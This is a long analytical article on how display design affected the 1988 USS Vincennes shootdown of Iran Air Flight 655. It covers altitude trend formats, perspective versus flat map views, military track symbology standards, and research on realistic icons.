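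In the U.S. Naval Institute article, Carlson, the frigate's captain, describes glancing at a console and seeing about 3,000 feet and 350 knots, then looking again and seeing "More altitude. More speed." He told his tactical action officer that the aircraft was slow, climbing, and no threat. He made this judgment even though the Vincennes had already reported the aircraft as an F-14 and he was evaluating it as one.

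The climb may have become more prominent in Carlson's account over time. The 1988 investigation lists four reasons for his judgment, which were how far from the Sides the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and the lack of precedent for such an attack. It records that he noted an altitude of 11,000 feet but does not list the climb among his reasons. He gave the fuller version in a 1992 interview, after he had begun publicly criticizing Rogers.

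Comparing the two ships also cannot isolate the effect of the displays, because the airliner was flying toward the Vincennes but across the path of the Sides, and the Sides was not maneuvering through a gun battle. Still, Carlson looked at a console twice and could compare what he saw. Rogers, who was relying on a spoken summary while he watched the gunboats, could not make that comparison.

Lieutenant William Montford, who was standing behind Rogers aboard the Vincennes, also saw the track climbing slowly, at about 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He warned Rogers that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising his hand. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Montford testified that he never saw any indication of a descent.

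### The dispute over blame

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data for tactical information. Crist put more of the responsibility on the operators. He wrote that the TIC could not have been reading the descent from his CRO, and that GW could have corrected the report immediately by looking at the CRO in front of him.

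Crist was right that the information was available, but he made the check sound easier than it was. A single glance at 12,000 would have exposed the mistake if GW had heard "7,800 feet", but not if he had heard only "descending". To check that, he needed a reliable earlier altitude or a second look. Even if the system worked as designed, it left operators to do a calculation that the computer could have done.

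Dotterway blamed a broader lack of feedback to correct errors, and the tapes support at least part of this view. The Vincennes's computer was transmitting altitudes of 10,500 and then 12,500 feet to other ships over Link 11 while operators aboard were reporting a descent. Nothing showed Rogers those altitudes alongside the operators' reports.

The U.S. Naval Institute article also criticizes the investigation, arguing that Fogarty accepted the operators' claims of a dive without judging whether they were truthful. The objection is fair, because scenario fulfillment assumes that the witnesses honestly reported what they had perceived. But the fact that their testimony conflicts with the tapes does not show that anyone lied, and the errors described above could have produced much of it.

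The mistaken altitude had reached the public by then. In August 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first account. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the reported descent had mattered. Crist thought that GW's last report might have been pivotal. Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake of the engagement but doubted that it had decided the outcome. He argued that an aircraft 9 miles away at more than 13,000 feet could still come down to attack the ship. That descent would require an angle of only about 13 degrees, which supports his argument. A correct report of a climb would have made an attack seem less likely but would not have ruled it out.

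### The recommendations on altitude

Fogarty recommended that the Chief of Naval Operations reassess the LSD's design "to allow the option of displaying altitude information directly". Crowe wanted the Navy to examine a way of marking a contact on the LSD as "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty's option would have shown Rogers the altitude, but he would still have had to remember earlier figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe's marking would have shown him that directly.

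Crowe also asked for more human engineering, meaning design based on how people perceive and use information. He and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had visited an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island, Virginia, and watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown. Crowe thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the crucial information should appear on the LSD so that senior officers would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays. He had described their reliance on subordinates as unavoidable, but this change would have reduced it.

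The Secretary of Defense approved the recommendations on 19 August 1988 and sent them to the Secretary of the Navy for action. Both altitude recommendations called for the Navy to study a change, and neither included a deadline or a finished design. The approval therefore does not show whether or when the Navy added either feature to its ships.

### Showing a trend on a flat map

The simplest trend display is an arrow beside the altitude, pointing up or down. Airliners' collision-avoidance displays show one for nearby aircraft climbing or descending at 500 feet per minute or more. Flight 655 was climbing about three times as fast, so the arrow would have pointed up. Operators can read an arrow quickly, but it does not distinguish a gentle descent from a steep dive. It also has to be placed carefully on a map, because an arrow pointing up the screen could be mistaken for a northward course.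 Crowe's words would avoid that confusion but take more space.

A signed vertical rate gives more detail. At 0654 it would have shown about +1,600 feet per minute for the airliner, compared with about −6,400 for the reported dive. But it adds another number to the screen, and an operator under pressure could read 1,600 as an altitude or repeat it over the voice circuit without its sign. Adding a unit and the word "climbing" would reduce that risk.

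Both formats require the computer to choose how much past data to use. With a short period, small errors in altitude make the rate fluctuate, while a longer period delays the response to a real dive. If the computer averages the change over the past 20 seconds and an aircraft climbing at 1,600 feet per minute suddenly dives at 6,400, the average turns negative after four seconds. With a 60-second period, it takes 12 seconds, which matters when a captain has less than a minute to decide. An aircraft flying at 385 knots covers about 1.3 nautical miles in that time.

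A history plot draws past altitudes as a line against time or range. Plotted against range, Flight 655's altitude would have risen in a nearly straight line from 4,000 feet at 40 miles to 7,000 at 30, 10,000 at 20 and almost 13,000 at 10. The plot would also have helped an operator who confused range with altitude, because the two would have been on different axes. The Navy's later TADMUS research program included a track profile of this kind in its redesigned console. But a plot takes up much more room than an arrow and is practical for only a few tracks at once. Perspective views, which draw altitude as height in the picture, are another alternative.

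The Vincennes crew had none of these formats, so the record cannot show which one operators would have read fastest or most accurately. The record does give a reason to use more than one. While Rogers was watching the gunboats, an arrow on the LSD could have shown him that the airliner reported as "descending" was climbing, if it appeared without his having to hook the airliner. GW and the TIC needed more detail, and a plot on their own consoles would have let them check the whole climb at a glance.

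## Flat maps and three-dimensional views for judging altitude

A plan view is a flat map seen from directly above, so altitude has to be shown as digits or in a separate plot. A perspective view shows the same airspace from an angle, with altitude drawn as height in the picture. Although the screen is still flat, operators can see roughly which aircraft are high and which are low without hooking each one.

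By 1994, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory were building a three-dimensional display for the Navy. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*, by Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, describes a screen that showed the earth's surface with coastlines and mountains, and small solid models of aircraft above it. Each model tilted to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and had a shadow on the surface directly below it. The operator could add a ruled vertical line from the aircraft to the surface and move the viewpoint anywhere above the earth. The laboratory later built a prototype for the area air defense commander, the officer who coordinates air defenses across a theater. Prosser, Dennehy and colleagues (2002) describe this prototype in *The Prototype Area Air Defense Commander Capability*.

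The main argument for the perspective display was that officers would not have to hook tracks and compare successive altitudes, as they did with plan views. Dennehy and colleagues also warned that people who cannot see an altitude may assume one that fits the situation, and may then find it hard to give up when they learn the real one. Something like this may have happened on the Vincennes. They cited a 1987 experiment by Ellis, McGreevy and Hitchcock, in which airline pilots avoiding other traffic had twice as much difficulty using altitude when it appeared as text on a plan view as when it was part of a perspective view. Dennehy and colleagues acknowledged that this result did not transfer directly to their display, which used a different kind of perspective.

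### How perspective mixes altitude with distance

A perspective view has to fit three dimensions onto a screen that has two. All the points along one line of sight therefore land on the same spot. Suppose the viewpoint is 30,000 feet above the sea and the line of sight is level. An aircraft's distance below the middle of the screen is then proportional to

(30,000 − altitude in feet) ÷ distance in miles.

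From a viewpoint at 30,000 feet, an aircraft at 10,000 feet and 20 miles away is 20,000 feet below the viewpoint, or 1,000 feet per mile of distance. An aircraft at 20,000 feet and 10 miles away is 10,000 feet below it, which gives the same ratio, as does a ship 30 miles away. All three symbols would appear at the same height on the screen, and they would overlap if they were on the same bearing.

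A plan view also loses information along the line of sight, but because it looks straight down, it loses only altitude and still shows map positions accurately. An angled view makes all three dimensions somewhat uncertain, as Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002) point out in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*.

Flight 655 shows how misleading this could be. The table puts the viewpoint 30,000 feet above the Vincennes, looking toward the airliner:

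| Range | Altitude | Feet below the viewpoint per mile | Angle below the horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 miles | 4,000 feet | 650 | 6.1° |
| 30 miles | 7,000 feet | 767 | 7.2° |
| 20 miles | 10,000 feet | 1,000 | 9.3° |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet | 1,469 | 13.6° |

The airliner tripled its altitude, but its symbol would have moved steadily down the screen because the aircraft was also getting closer. A crew expecting an attack could easily have mistaken this for a dive. Moving the viewpoint 20 miles behind the ship would have slowed the symbol's downward movement but not reversed it.

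A vertical line from the aircraft to the sea would have made the picture clearer, but perspective would also change the line's apparent length. If an aircraft made the descent that the Vincennes's TIC recalled, from 11,000 feet at 15 miles to 10,000 at 10, its line would grow by more than a third on the screen, because the approach would enlarge it more than the descent shortened it. An operator would have to read the marks on the line, not just judge its length. The tilt of the model would give a better clue, but only if the display exaggerated it. Flight 655 was climbing at just over 2 degrees in its last minute, which would be almost invisible on a small model.

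### Why distant things look too close together

In a perspective picture, depth shrinks faster with distance than width does. An island a mile wide looks half as wide at 20 miles as it does at 10, but the mile of sea between 20 and 21 miles takes up only about a quarter of the screen height of the mile between 10 and 11. The farther strip looks smaller both because it is more distant and because the viewer sees it at a shallower angle. Width shrinks in proportion to distance, while depth along the surface shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the distance.

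People tend to apply the scale for widths to depths, a mistake that Smallman and St. John (2005) call cross-scaling in *Naive Realism*. A viewer who judges the nearer mile of sea correctly will expect the farther one to be half as tall on the screen. It is only a quarter as tall, so the viewer reads it as about half a mile. They report that 71% of a large sample of psychology students made the same error in line drawings, and that it also appeared in the diagrams of a textbook on perception.

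Smallman and colleagues measured the error by asking people to adjust ten posts in a scene to match the length of a reference post. The posts ran across the scene, into it or straight up, and participants saw them from four angles ranging from 22.5 degrees to 90 degrees (directly overhead). Participants corrected too little for how much the view shortened depth and too much for how much it shortened height. They would therefore tend to judge distant aircraft as too close together and too high. Participants matched lengths correctly both across the scene and into it only in the overhead view, which could not show height.

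### Shape against relative position

These errors matter less for some tasks than for others. In *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain*, St. John, Oonk and Cowen (2000) list six earlier studies that favored perspective views, three that favored flat ones and one that found little difference. They suspected that the results depended on the task. A perspective view should help people understand an object's shape, because it combines all three dimensions in one picture, but should make it harder to judge exactly where one object is relative to another.

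St. John, Cowen, Smallman and Oonk (2001) tested this idea with shapes made of cubes. Participants matched a picture of a block to one of three real blocks on a table faster and more accurately with a perspective view than with a set of flat views. But they were far faster with flat views from the top, front and side when asked which cube was directly beneath a ball hanging above the block. They were also faster and more accurate with flat views when they counted the moves, cube by cube, from a marked cube to the ball.

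The ball task is closer to air defense because an aircraft is also a small object above a surface. But the task was hard to do with perspective pictures. One picture left the ball's position ambiguous, so the researchers supplied two, and participants had to work out how they fit together. A line from the ball down to the block might have made the task easy.

St. John and colleagues then repeated the comparison with real terrain. Participants saw areas of 7 by 9 miles in one of three forms, which were a shaded view from 45 degrees, a shaded view from directly above, and a map with contour lines colored by altitude:

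| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the view that someone standing on the ground would see | 18 | Faster with both shaded views than with the contour map |
| Decide whether one point is visible from another | 27 | Faster with the 45-degree view than with the contour map, with no reliable difference in accuracy |
| Decide which of two points is higher | 27 | More accurate with the contour map than with either shaded view, with no reliable difference in speed |

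The last result favors flat maps for judging altitude, but the overhead viewpoint alone did not produce the advantage. Participants did worse with the shaded view than with the contour map, though both were seen from directly above. The main difference was that the contour map showed altitude explicitly, in color, which probably accounts for much of its advantage.

The kind of judgment required may also explain why Ellis's airline pilots did better with a perspective view. *Combining 2D and 3D Views for Orientation and Relative Position Tasks* describes the "proximity compatibility principle", according to which a perspective view helps when a task combines several dimensions and a flat view helps when it involves only one or two. A pilot avoiding a collision must consider altitude, distance and direction together, while reading an altitude or checking whether an aircraft is climbing involves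 fewer dimensions.

### How quickly people find altitude on each display

In a 1997 experiment by Baumann, Blanksteen and Dennehy, participants found descending aircraft faster in a perspective view than on a plan view with standard Navy symbols. But the perspective view showed descent by tilting the aircraft, while participants with the plan view had to hook each track and read digits in a separate window. Because the displays differed in viewpoint, symbols and how participants checked for descent, the faster times don't establish that perspective itself was better for this simpler task.

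Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001), in *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons*, separated these differences in two experiments, each with 32 students who did not know military symbols. In the first, every display used vertical posts whose length showed altitude, with arrowheads for climbing and descending. Participants searched for six matching tracks among 48. They found altitudes, climbs and descents as quickly on flat displays as on perspective displays.

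In the second experiment, some participants saw posts and arrows and others saw digits, such as "9,000 ft" and "+25 ft/sec" (1,500 feet per minute, close to Flight 655's rate of climb). Each participant searched once with this information always visible and once with it hidden until the cursor was over a track. Hiding it added about 11.6 seconds to the search for six tracks, and using digits instead of posts and arrows added about 2.4 seconds. When the displays gave the information the same way, participants were about 4.4 seconds faster with the plan view.

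The 1997 result therefore came from having to hook tracks, not from the flat map. The remaining 4.4 seconds are harder to interpret because the experiment always paired the plan view with abstract symbols and the perspective view with realistic models, and the models may have caused some of the delay. The experiment also used only three altitudes, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 feet, so the posts did not have to show small differences.

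Even so, the result counts against the design of the 1988 consoles, which combined the two slower options. It also suggests a simpler remedy than a perspective view, because on a plan view the computer can make a post's length depend on altitude alone. Flight 655's post would have lengthened throughout its approach, whereas an actual descent would have shortened it.

The advantage of showing altitude directly may disappear on a crowded screen. In *Building Situation Awareness*, Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues tested 45 people, most of them active-duty Navy personnel, with a static picture of 296 tracks and fixed points in and around the Persian Gulf. One task was to find every commercial aircraft over water below 25,000 feet. Three of the 30 commercial aircraft over water were low enough. Participants with flat maps had to move the cursor over an aircraft to read its altitude. Those with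 a perspective view, a version of the area air defense commander prototype, could see altitude from vertical lines, which the researchers had stretched tenfold to make differences clearer. The researchers expected the perspective view to be faster, but it gave no benefit.

The test put the perspective view at some disadvantage. Participants could not zoom in or move the viewpoint, and the colored background made the lines harder to see. They also had to point at an aircraft to get its track number, whichever display they used, which reduced the benefit of seeing altitude without pointing. But exact altitude may be hard to read in perspective views generally, since a line can show that an aircraft is high without showing whether it is at 24,000 or 26,000 feet.

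Perspective views also did poorly in a test of how quickly people come to understand a battle. In *Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays* (2000), three groups of 13 people watched a nine-minute naval air-defense scenario. One group had a perspective view with realistic models, another had a plan view with similar models, and the third had a plan view with symbols. Every 30 seconds, the researchers stopped the scenario and asked participants what they remembered about four randomly chosen tracks.

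The perspective group improved fastest, but it started at a third of the flat-symbol group's level and took four minutes to catch up, more than half the time Flight 655 was in the air. It did better only on details that the models showed directly and the plan views showed only in pop-up text. Unfamiliarity, which training could reduce, may explain some of the slow start, but the slow start still counts against the idea that a realistic view is easy to understand at a glance.

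### Drop lines, second views and headsets

The most successful improvement to perspective views is the drop line, a vertical line from each aircraft to the surface. In *Track Location Enhancements for Perspective View Displays*, Cowen, Smallman and Schiller (2000) had participants look at tracks on a screen and then mark their positions with pins on a blank paper map. Drop lines and shadows directly below the aircraft both made the perspective view as accurate as a plan view for locating tracks over the ground. Drop lines gave the best results overall. Drawing distant aircraft smaller helped only when the display had neither drop lines nor shadows.

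Operators can also resolve some of the ambiguity by moving the viewpoint. *Effect of computer graphics enhancements on spatial performance using perspective displays* reports that rotating the scene significantly improved judgments of elevation, while shading and computer-generated shadows did not help. But rotation takes time, and the operator then has to work out again which way is north. The Vincennes's officers were already changing the scales of their displays during a gun battle, and rotation would have given them one more control to manage.

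A side view next to the map avoids perspective by plotting altitude against distance. Operators have to look back and forth to match each aircraft's symbols in the two views. In the block experiments, matching the views slowed participants down when they had to understand a shape, but they still located the ball faster with three flat views than with two perspective ones. A captain interested in one approaching aircraft should be able to match its symbols fairly easily if the display highlights them in both views.

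Smallman and colleagues' 2002 review also describes two experiments that suggest using perspective and flat views at different stages of a task. Participants placing a chain of antennas across hilly terrain, out of sight of enemy units, did better with a flat map. When they only had to choose the most promising of three routes, they were much faster with a perspective view. The researchers proposed that people "orient" themselves with a perspective view and then "operate" with a flat one. Participants placed antennas best with both views side by side, but the improvement was small, perhaps because they had to find their place again each time they switched views. Consistent landmarks in the two views might help.

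Switching from a perspective view to a flat map suits planning better than the last minute of an engagement. An air-defense commander could use the perspective view to see how mountains block a radar, then the flat map to position ships. A captain deciding whether to fire at a single aircraft has little use for the perspective view and little time to switch.

Stereoscopic screens and headsets, which show each eye a slightly different picture, might reduce the ambiguity further. A headset can also change the view as the wearer moves. The Navy's researchers used ordinary flat screens, so their results do not establish how well these devices would work. Smallman and colleagues doubted that more depth cues would solve the problem. They noted that a still perspective picture may have only three of the ten cues available to normal vision, but that a display with all ten would only match normal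 vision, and people with normal vision still misjudge distance.

A headset could partly avoid this objection by showing the battle as a model on a table. Smallman and St. John note that people judge space accurately within arm's reach, where touch and movement constantly correct their judgments. But altitude would still be tiny compared with the width of the area a warship watches. In a model one meter wide covering 500 nautical miles, an aircraft at 40,000 feet would be 1.3 centimeters above the table. Ten seconds of Flight 655's climb would raise its symbol by less than a tenth of a millimeter. Even if the model stretched altitude tenfold, as Winters and colleagues did, the symbol would rise by less than a millimeter. The wearer would still need an arrow or a number to tell that the airliner was climbing.

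## Symbols, labels and map lines for friend, hostile and unknown

Tactical symbols show a track's identity through shape and color, but very little about how the crew assigned that identity. On the Vincennes, a label, a text tag and a line on the map all made Flight 655 look more threatening than the evidence justified.

### Shapes for single-color screens

The US Navy authorized development of the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), its first digital combat system at sea, in April 1956 (Boslaugh, *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*). On a single-color screen, shape had to show both an object's identity and whether it was in the air, on the sea or under water. *Evaluation of symbol sets for naval tactical displays* (McFadden, Jeon and colleagues, 2008) describes the scheme, in which a circle stands for a friend, a diamond for a hostile and a square for an unknown. The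 whole shape means a ship, the top half an aircraft and the bottom half a submarine. A hostile aircraft is therefore a caret and a friendly one an arch.

Three shapes and one rule for cutting them produce nine symbols. The rule is easy to remember because the top half of a shape stands for things above the sea. This simplicity probably explains the design better than any natural link between the shapes and the identities. Other outlines would also have worked if operators could tell them apart, though a diamond may look more menacing than a circle.

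The drawback is that an aircraft symbol has only half an outline to show identity. In the version that McFadden and colleagues tested, the symbol for a friendly ship was about 8 millimeters high at normal viewing distance, and the one for a friendly aircraft was about 3.5 millimeters. Navies also added symbols for neutral tracks and other cases as needed, so there is no single version of the NTDS symbols.

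### The common standards

British and French armies adopted blue for allies and red for enemies on their maps during the First World War. Color screens made the same coding possible at sea. In the early 1990s a NATO working group drafted a naval standard that kept the NTDS outlines, filled them with color and put small icons inside. The American military then included many of these ideas in MIL-STD-2525, a standard for all its services.

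The current US standard is MIL-STD-2525E, *Joint Military Symbology* (US Department of Defense, 2022), dated 31 December. NATO's counterpart is APP-6, and its current version, Edition E, was published in October (NATO, 2023). An earlier NATO edition traces the symbols for air and sea tracks to NTDS, among other sources.

Davidson and Wetzel (2007), in *Common Navy Warfighting Display Symbology Implementation Guide*, adapted MIL-STD-2525 for American warships. They worked from an earlier edition, 2525B, so a current console may differ in detail. Their guide gives these categories:

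| Identity | Meaning | Shape | Fill | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Not yet evaluated | Clover | Yellow | Alternating black and white |
| Unknown | Evaluated but not identified | Clover | Yellow | Solid |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, from its characteristics, behavior or origin | Circle | Blue | Alternating |
| Friend | Belongs to a declared friendly nation | Circle | Blue | Solid |
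| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Square | Green | Solid |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile, from its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality | Diamond | Red | Alternating |
| Hostile | Declared to belong to an opposing side | Diamond | Red | Solid |

These are the shapes for ships. As in NTDS, aircraft symbols lack the bottom of the shape and submarine symbols lack the top. Astute Systems' *Military Symbology*, the documentation for a display software package, lists the same colors, with dashed borders for the pending, assumed friend and suspect categories.

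### One track from unknown to hostile

Flight 655 can serve as an example of how the parts fit together. At 0651 it was at 7,000 feet and flying at about 350 knots. With the symbols in the Navy guide, a console would have built up the track like this:

1. The frame is a clover with its bottom cut off, for an unknown object in the air.
2. The fill is yellow, which repeats the identity that the shape already shows.
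3. The icon in the middle shows the type of aircraft, in black for military and white for civil. It stays blank until someone decides on a type.
4. The speed leader runs from the center of the symbol along the aircraft's course, and its length is proportional to speed.
5. Text tags to the right read "TN 4131", "3:6760" for the Mode III reply and "7.0KFt" for the altitude. Two more lines hold up to 12 characters each of the operator's own text.
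6. Modifiers go around the outside. A "T" in a small box at the upper left marks the track as tactically significant, as the Vincennes's system had done at 0648.

The frame, fill and icon together fit into a 24-by-24-pixel square, about 5 millimeters across. The guide recommends leaving the text tags off until an operator asks for them.

If an operator changes the identity to suspect, the clover becomes the top of a diamond, the yellow becomes red and the border starts to alternate between black and white. The speed leader and the text do not change. If the operator then changes the identity to hostile, only the border changes, becoming solid. An order to engage with a missile is easier to see than this change, because it adds the label "ENG-M" above the symbol.

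Changing a track from suspect to hostile therefore alters the screen much less than changing it from unknown to suspect, even though hostile is the firmer judgment. Broken borders are also hard to see at this size. McFadden and colleagues report that American evaluators of the NATO draft could not make dashed outlines clearly visible. Davidson and Wetzel's alternating border has no gaps, and they write that Navy research supported replacing 2525B's question mark for suspects with it. But the guide lets operators shrink tracks to dots, which have no border, so suspects and hostiles become identical red dots.

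One argument for making suspect and hostile tracks look alike is that an operator scanning for threats wants to find both quickly, and red groups them together. If Crowe was right that the F-14 label made no practical difference, a small visual difference between suspect and hostile may be enough. The similarity is less helpful to a captain deciding whether to fire, who needs to know when a track is still only suspected to be hostile.

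### What the symbol leaves out

None of these parts shows who assigned the identity, when, or on what evidence. The border indicates confidence only roughly, by separating "assumed" identities from the rest. A suspect track that an experienced supervisor has studied for five minutes looks the same as one that a computer rule labeled a second ago.

*MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, another American standard for track symbols, contains a partial exception. It puts an "N" inside the symbol when the identification came from a non-cooperative target recognition device, which recognizes an aircraft without needing a reply from it. The operator can then see what kind of evidence supports the identification, but not how strong it is. Later designs are meant to show a machine's uncertainty in the symbol itself.

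Operators can also record doubt in the free text. Davidson and Wetzel's sample tags include "Civil?" for an aircraft and "POSSUB" for a possible submarine. A question mark takes almost no space, but the guide doesn't require one, so the operator has to think of adding it.

### The airliner's label, tag and airway

The label "unknown, assumed enemy" on Flight 655 meant that the crew did not know what the aircraft was and should regard it as an enemy. An F-14 leaving Bandar Abbas would have received the same label under the standing order, so the label could not help anyone tell a fighter from an airliner.

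The label could still look like evidence. Crowe's endorsement of the US Department of Defense investigation lists problems that Rogers could neither control nor discount, including that the "unidentified assumed hostile" contact had taken off from a military airfield. The crew had assigned the label because of where the aircraft came from, so the label and the takeoff overlap as reasons for suspicion, but they are easy to count as two separate ones. A display that gave the reason, such as "assumed enemy: from Iran", would have made the overlap easier to notice. Under the definitions in the Navy guide, an aircraft's origin can still make it a suspect, and the symbol does not show that this was the reason.

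The "F-14" tag had a different problem, in that it was not linked to the IFF reading behind it. The military IFF reply, probably from another aircraft on the ground, appeared on one challenge or possibly two. An operator then typed the tag onto the LSD, where it would remain until someone removed it. It did not change when the TIC's next challenge brought only a Mode III reply. A senior officer who looked at the LSD after that saw "F-14" and had no way to tell that a second check had failed to repeat the brief reading it was based on.

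The 24-character tag could also have shown the doubt, the evidence and the time, as in "F-14? M2 ONCE 0650", which uses 18 characters. An operator can't realistically type this during a gun battle, but a console could add the time and source automatically. Crowe wanted ships operating among commercial aircraft to have a more formal process for designating targets. That might have led someone to question the tag before it went on the shared map, but it would also have taken time, and this crew had only minutes.

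The way the ship's displays showed the airway also made the aircraft look suspicious. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the displays marked it with a single line, slightly off its true center. Flight 655 was 3 or 4 miles from the centerline and therefore at least 6 miles inside the edge. When the display shows only a line, an aircraft 3 or 4 miles from it appears to have left its route. On a 42-inch screen showing 128 miles across, a band drawn to scale would have been about six and a half inches wide, with the airliner about an inch from the middle.

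Rogers relied on his experience in the Gulf as well as the map. According to Crowe, that experience suggested that airliners tried hard to stay on the centerline, so Rogers considered a deviation of 3 or 4 miles unusual. Drawing the airway as a band might not have changed his mind. Shading the band to show where earlier airliners had flown would have tested his belief more directly, and would also have made a small error in the line matter less.

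Crowe considered the air corridor question peripheral. Corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, and he thought an attacker would probably prefer to fly in one if it confused the target. He was right that being inside the corridor was weak evidence of a civil flight. But drawing the corridor as a line could make an aircraft inside the corridor but off the line look suspicious, and Crowe himself mentioned the distance from the centerline in describing what Rogers faced.

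### How well people tell the symbols apart

McFadden and colleagues tested NTDS outlines and filled 2525B shapes, each with and without color, on ten people. They drew the NTDS outlines with thicker lines than older consoles had used. Each screen had 50 symbols at random positions, and participants counted the three to six that matched a target.

Color made participants faster with both sets. Without color, they were faster with the NTDS outlines than with the 2525B shapes, but the two sets did not differ significantly when color was added. The researchers also timed participants as they searched for each symbol among copies of one other, to work out which symbols people found similar. In the single-color 2525B set, friendly and hostile aircraft were hard to tell apart, because a circle and a diamond look much alike when they are small, solid and missing their lower parts. Color largely removed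 this confusion.

This result supports showing identity with both color and shape, so that either is enough on its own. Color makes searching fast, while shape still works if a screen loses a color channel, sunlight washes out the display or the operator is color-blind. But the 2525B shapes may be a poor backup for aircraft, since people confused them when shape was the only cue.

Participants generally found aircraft and submarines more slowly than ships in both symbol sets, because the cut at the top or bottom was a weak cue. In 2525B, neutral aircraft, ships and submarines are all green squares that differ only in whether a thin line is missing from the bottom or top. Participants in the pilot study could barely tell them apart, so the researchers left them out of the experiment. Davidson and Wetzel later recommended cutting a notch into neutral symbols that have no icon, a change that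 improved performance in the Navy's tests.

Earlier American trials had suggested a larger advantage for filled symbols. Experienced operators recognized tracks faster with the NATO draft's symbols than with three alternatives, including colored NTDS outlines. McFadden and colleagues point out that later studies favoring the NATO symbols, or finding no difference, had displayed them on medium gray, which makes colors look stronger, and the NTDS symbols on dark or strongly colored backgrounds. The difference disappeared when researchers gave the NTDS symbols stronger colors.

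The main benefit of the newer symbols may therefore be the space inside them for icons, which save time when they show what the operator is looking for. Winters and colleagues had some participants look for oil tankers among 44 neutral ships. With colored NTDS symbols, they had to point at the ships one by one to read the type, and they took 86 seconds on average. With 2525B symbols, which had the letters "OT" on each tanker, they took 35. Counting fighters among 12 suspect aircraft took 30 seconds with the NTDS symbols and 17 with the 2525B symbols. Neither set showed whether a friendly aircraft had answered an encrypted IFF challenge, and both groups took about 40 seconds to search for the ones that had not.

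Icons can also slow other searches. In a second experiment by McFadden and colleagues, nine people counted 2525B symbols by identity and domain, with and without icons. The icons slowed counting of ships and submarines but not aircraft. Part of the slowdown came from mines and decoys, whose icons replace the frame instead of sitting inside it. A background map had no reliable overall effect, although it made hostile ships without icons slower to find.

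Davidson and Wetzel report that coloring commercial aircraft purple significantly improved operators' ability to tell them from military aircraft. The 2008 edition of the symbol standard, *MIL-STD-2525C*, includes purple as an option for civil tracks but keeps suspect and hostile tracks red. Under that scheme, Flight 655 would have been red because it was an assumed enemy. Purple therefore helps only after a crew has accepted that an aircraft is civil.

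### The case for one standard and the complaints about it

Changing from one symbol set to another is risky because a square means "unknown" in NTDS and "neutral" in MIL-STD-2525. Someone trained on the newer symbols who looks at an older single-color screen could mistake an unidentified aircraft for a harmless one. The opposite mistake, taking a neutral aircraft for an unidentified one, is safer for the ship but not for the aircraft.

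McFadden and colleagues write that tests of the NATO draft found little evidence that NTDS habits caused errors. This is only partly reassuring, because the draft kept an indented square for unknown tracks. The swap came with MIL-STD-2525, and McFadden and colleagues could not test it in their own experiments because they had dropped the neutral symbols. Davidson and Wetzel note that one version of the Navy's maritime command system offered both symbol sets as alternatives, so sailors could meet both on the same equipment.

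The same letter can also have different meanings. MIL-STD-1477C uses "N" to mark a non-cooperative identification, but the Navy guide uses it for "non-real-time". There it appears in a box outside the frame and warns that the track data are not live. An operator who knew only the first meaning could mistake this warning for support for the identification.

Such conflicts are the best argument for a common standard. The foreword to the US Department of Defense's *Common Warfighting Symbology* (2008) lists removing conflicts between symbol sets as a main purpose. Davidson and Wetzel add that people would need less training to move between systems, and that more detailed symbols would allow better filtering and automation. The argument is strongest where several services share tracks, because the person who assigns an identity may be on a different ship or in a different service from the person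 who acts on it.

One complaint about a shared symbol standard is that it contains far more than any one crew needs. The current American edition runs to 765 pages, largely because it covers every service's symbols. An air-defense operator would use only a small part of it, and even that part can be hard to fit to a particular ship. When the Navy compared the symbols on Aegis displays with MIL-STD-2525, it found no adequate match for many of the Aegis symbols for special points.

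Later editions let users assemble symbols from parts. *Build your own military symbology*, a post on the military forum RallyPoint, describes this as more flexible but possibly hard to understand at first. On a warship, this flexibility can make more work for a crew member who may have to recognize, in seconds, a symbol someone else assembled. McFadden and colleagues recommend showing only a few clearly different icons at a time, which a crew can do without changing the standard.

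Operators who use the same symbol standard can still see different displays. The Navy guide lets them choose filled or hollow symbols, adjust symbol brightness, turn text tags on or off, and reduce whole groups of tracks to dots. These options help people with different jobs, but when two officers discuss the same suspect aircraft, one could be looking at a red diamond with its altitude beside it and the other at a plain red dot.

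## Realistic icons and why operators prefer them

A display can also show each track as a small lifelike model of a ship or aircraft, as the Johns Hopkins air-defense displays did. In principle nobody has to learn such icons, because the icon for an aircraft carrier looks like an aircraft carrier. Winters and colleagues write that Navy operators had responded well to realistic icons ever since ships first carried them. In track-identification tests, however, participants were generally slower and less accurate with realistic icons than with abstract symbols that also showed the type.

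Smallman and St. John explain this gap with naive realism, their theory of what people believe about their own eyesight. They define it as "the misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays".

### Why seeing feels reliable

Smallman and St. John argue that vision takes time and effort, and that it gives people an incomplete and inaccurate view of a scene. But seeing seems immediate, effortless, complete and accurate, so people conclude that a lifelike picture on a screen will be just as easy to take in.

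Interpreting a visual scene feels easy because the brain does the work outside awareness. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, thought programming a computer to do it was simple enough to assign to an undergraduate as a summer project. The student failed. Smallman and St. John added that computers in 2005 still drew scenes far better than they interpreted them. That comparison is dated because computer vision has improved enormously since, but the decades it took support their point that the task is hard.

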